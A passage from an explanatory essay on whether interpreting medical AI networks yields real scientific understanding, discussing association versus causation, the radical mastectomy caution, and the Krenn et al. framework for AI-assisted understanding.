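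The estimate can be wrong because the network is imperfect or because there are too few films. Freiesleben and colleagues calculate a margin of error for each. In their example, which relates Portuguese pupils' language grades to their maths grades, most of the uncertainty came from the network. The result was reliable only in the middle range of grades, where there were enough pupils. The full margin of error also depends on the untestable assumption that the training method gets the answer right on average, which would be false if the retrained networks all shared a bias.

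Widening the heart in a film and running the network again shows an auditor whether the network's score depends on heart width. But the edited film might combine a failing heart with an athlete's lungs, and we could learn little about any real patient from its score. Averaging the network's scores over real films avoids this problem, and it would correctly show no association for a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions only by correcting for other features. However, it works only for features that someone can already measure, so it can be used to check a candidate feature but not to find one.

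Freiesleben and colleagues called the analysis of single model elements "a hopeless enterprise", partly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. That now looks too strong, since sparse autoencoders have produced features that predict disease at several hospitals. They also argued that changing an element rarely has the expected effect. That claim has held up better, as Bouzid and colleagues found when they tried to steer a report-writing model.

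### From association to cause

Even a correct answer to the question about heart width would establish only an association. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have high blood pressure, and that 160 of those 200 have wide hearts, as do 80 of the other 800. Suppose also that, regardless of heart width, 20% of people with high blood pressure and 5% of the others have a stroke.

| Heart on the film | People with high blood pressure | Other people | Strokes | Risk |
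|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 160 | 80 | 32 + 4 = 36 | 15% |
| Normal | 40 | 720 | 8 + 36 = 44 | 5.8% |

A network that measured only heart width would correctly give scores of 0.15 for wide hearts and 0.058 for normal ones. Widening a normal heart in the image would raise its score from 0.058 to 0.15. This accurately describes the network, but the edit changes only which group of people the image resembles. A treatment that shrank people's hearts without changing their blood pressure would not prevent any strokes.

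Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better explanations of them are not enough to understand the phenomenon being modeled. Researchers check that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. In the stroke example, both checks would succeed perfectly, but neither examines how the body produces a stroke. Learning that takes outside evidence, such as established theory or an experiment on the body itself.

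Oh and Jin add that an explanation needs some outside support, or at least a way to test it, to count as even a serious hypothesis. Trunk fat meets this standard as an explanation of the diabetes predictions because it is a known risk factor and a CT scan can measure it, but "something about the liver and bile ducts" barely meets it.

How much the gap matters depends on what doctors want to do. An association that holds in new patients is enough to tell a patient what to expect, but doctors need a cause to choose what in the body to treat. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes a disagreement in the literature over whether medical explanations must meet causal standards or only need to perform well. Some of that disagreement may arise because people have different uses in mind.

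### The radical mastectomy argument

Some critics think that plausible explanations do more harm than good in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote an example from the philosopher Alex John London. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials later showed that this theory was false. Another critic they quote cites drugs that doctors gave after heart attacks to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, but that increased deaths from those rhythms.

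London worries that an interpretable network would encourage people to make the same kind of mistake, by taking associations that are useful for one prediction and relying on them for something else. This could easily happen with TAF. A surgeon who thought contact with fat caused a poor outlook might start cutting away more of the fat around colon tumours, and the reasoning would be close to that behind radical mastectomy.

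Blackman and Veerapen reply that some leads will be misguided, and that following them up is the scientific method. The history of mastectomy partly supports them. The theory predicted fewer recurrences after bigger operations, which trials could test. Surgeons did harm by acting on the theory for so long before anyone tested it.

Trials alone can also mislead when the treatment decision comes from a network. Another author in the same review points out that a drug's effect usually carries over to ordinary practice better than a network's accuracy does. A network for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but could not grade many of the photographs from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Trials at well-lit hospitals would not have revealed this problem, but someone who knew which features the network needed might have predicted it.

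*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) proposes inspecting a network to see what data it used, then having scientists work out why. When the network's choice conflicts with existing knowledge, they have a reason to run new experiments. Mengaldo warns that the pattern may be spurious, but the scheme assumes that the model has learned something causal, and for most medical networks researchers still need to find out whether it has.

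### What would count as understanding?

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways AI could help scientific understanding. It could be a microscope that shows what experiments can't, a muse that gives scientists ideas, or an agent that understands something itself. The paper's microscopes are mostly simulations, for example of the moving parts of the coronavirus's spike protein. Inspecting a trained network for new concepts, which Olah called microscope AI, is a muse in this scheme.

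Krenn and colleagues had found no example of an agent when they wrote their survey, and the only concepts they knew of that people had recovered from networks were old ones. The survey covered mainly physics, chemistry and biology, and did not include TAF, which had appeared the year before. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero came a year after the survey.

Krenn and colleagues take their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Under this definition, scientists understand something if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Krenn and colleagues turn this into a test. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately about various situations. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are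 better, the teacher has understood the theory.

The people whom Delavari and colleagues trained to tell men's retinas from women's got better at picking the man's retina, but they had no theory from which to predict, say, what should happen to the blood vessels at puberty.

Suppose someone proposed that the fat cells in TAF feed the tumour. A pathologist who understood this theory could predict that a layer of scar tissue between the tumour and the fat would reduce the danger. That would fit the small American study in which TAF without direct contact did not clearly worsen survival. The theory might still be wrong, but a doctor could use it to reason about a case that nobody has described, which the name "tumour-adipose feature" does not allow.

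### Patterns too diffuse for words

Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that truly understands something can always explain it to a person, even if it is far beyond current knowledge. In contrast, *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) allows that AI systems may one day represent aspects of nature that people can't, because of the limits of human thought. It still urges scientists to extract as much insight from these systems as possible.

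A pattern can be too complex for a person to use even when each part of it is simple. Suppose a disease slightly changes 400 independent properties of an X-ray, each by 0.15 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for race, a network that combined them all would reach an AUC of 0.98. Any one property gives only 0.54, and a radiologist who mastered five would reach 0.59. Each property might have a simple definition, but confirming just one would require X-rays from about 1,400 people, and no one could combine all 400 by eye.

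Some patterns are easier to see than to describe. The radiologists in the study by Weiss and colleagues learned to predict death from an overall impression they could not fully explain, and the StylEx panel saw changes it could not describe. Such patterns can still be taught by example, so being unable to name a feature doesn't show that people can't learn it.

Scientists can learn from a pattern even if they can't name or see it. If a network predicts much better than the best theory, as with the aftershocks, the theory is probably missing something. Researchers can also treat the network's score as a measurement and look for what goes with it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with MRI scans of their high-risk patients. Wulczyn and colleagues calculated how much of a score the known features account for in colon cancer, which puts a rough limit on how much is left to describe.

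*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) warns that scientists could accumulate reliable knowledge while losing the ability to challenge it. A hospital might treat its patients better for years by using a score based on 400 faint properties. If a new X-ray machine then made the score unreliable, no radiologist could tell by looking at a film, and the hospital would find out only by checking the predictions against what happened to its patients.
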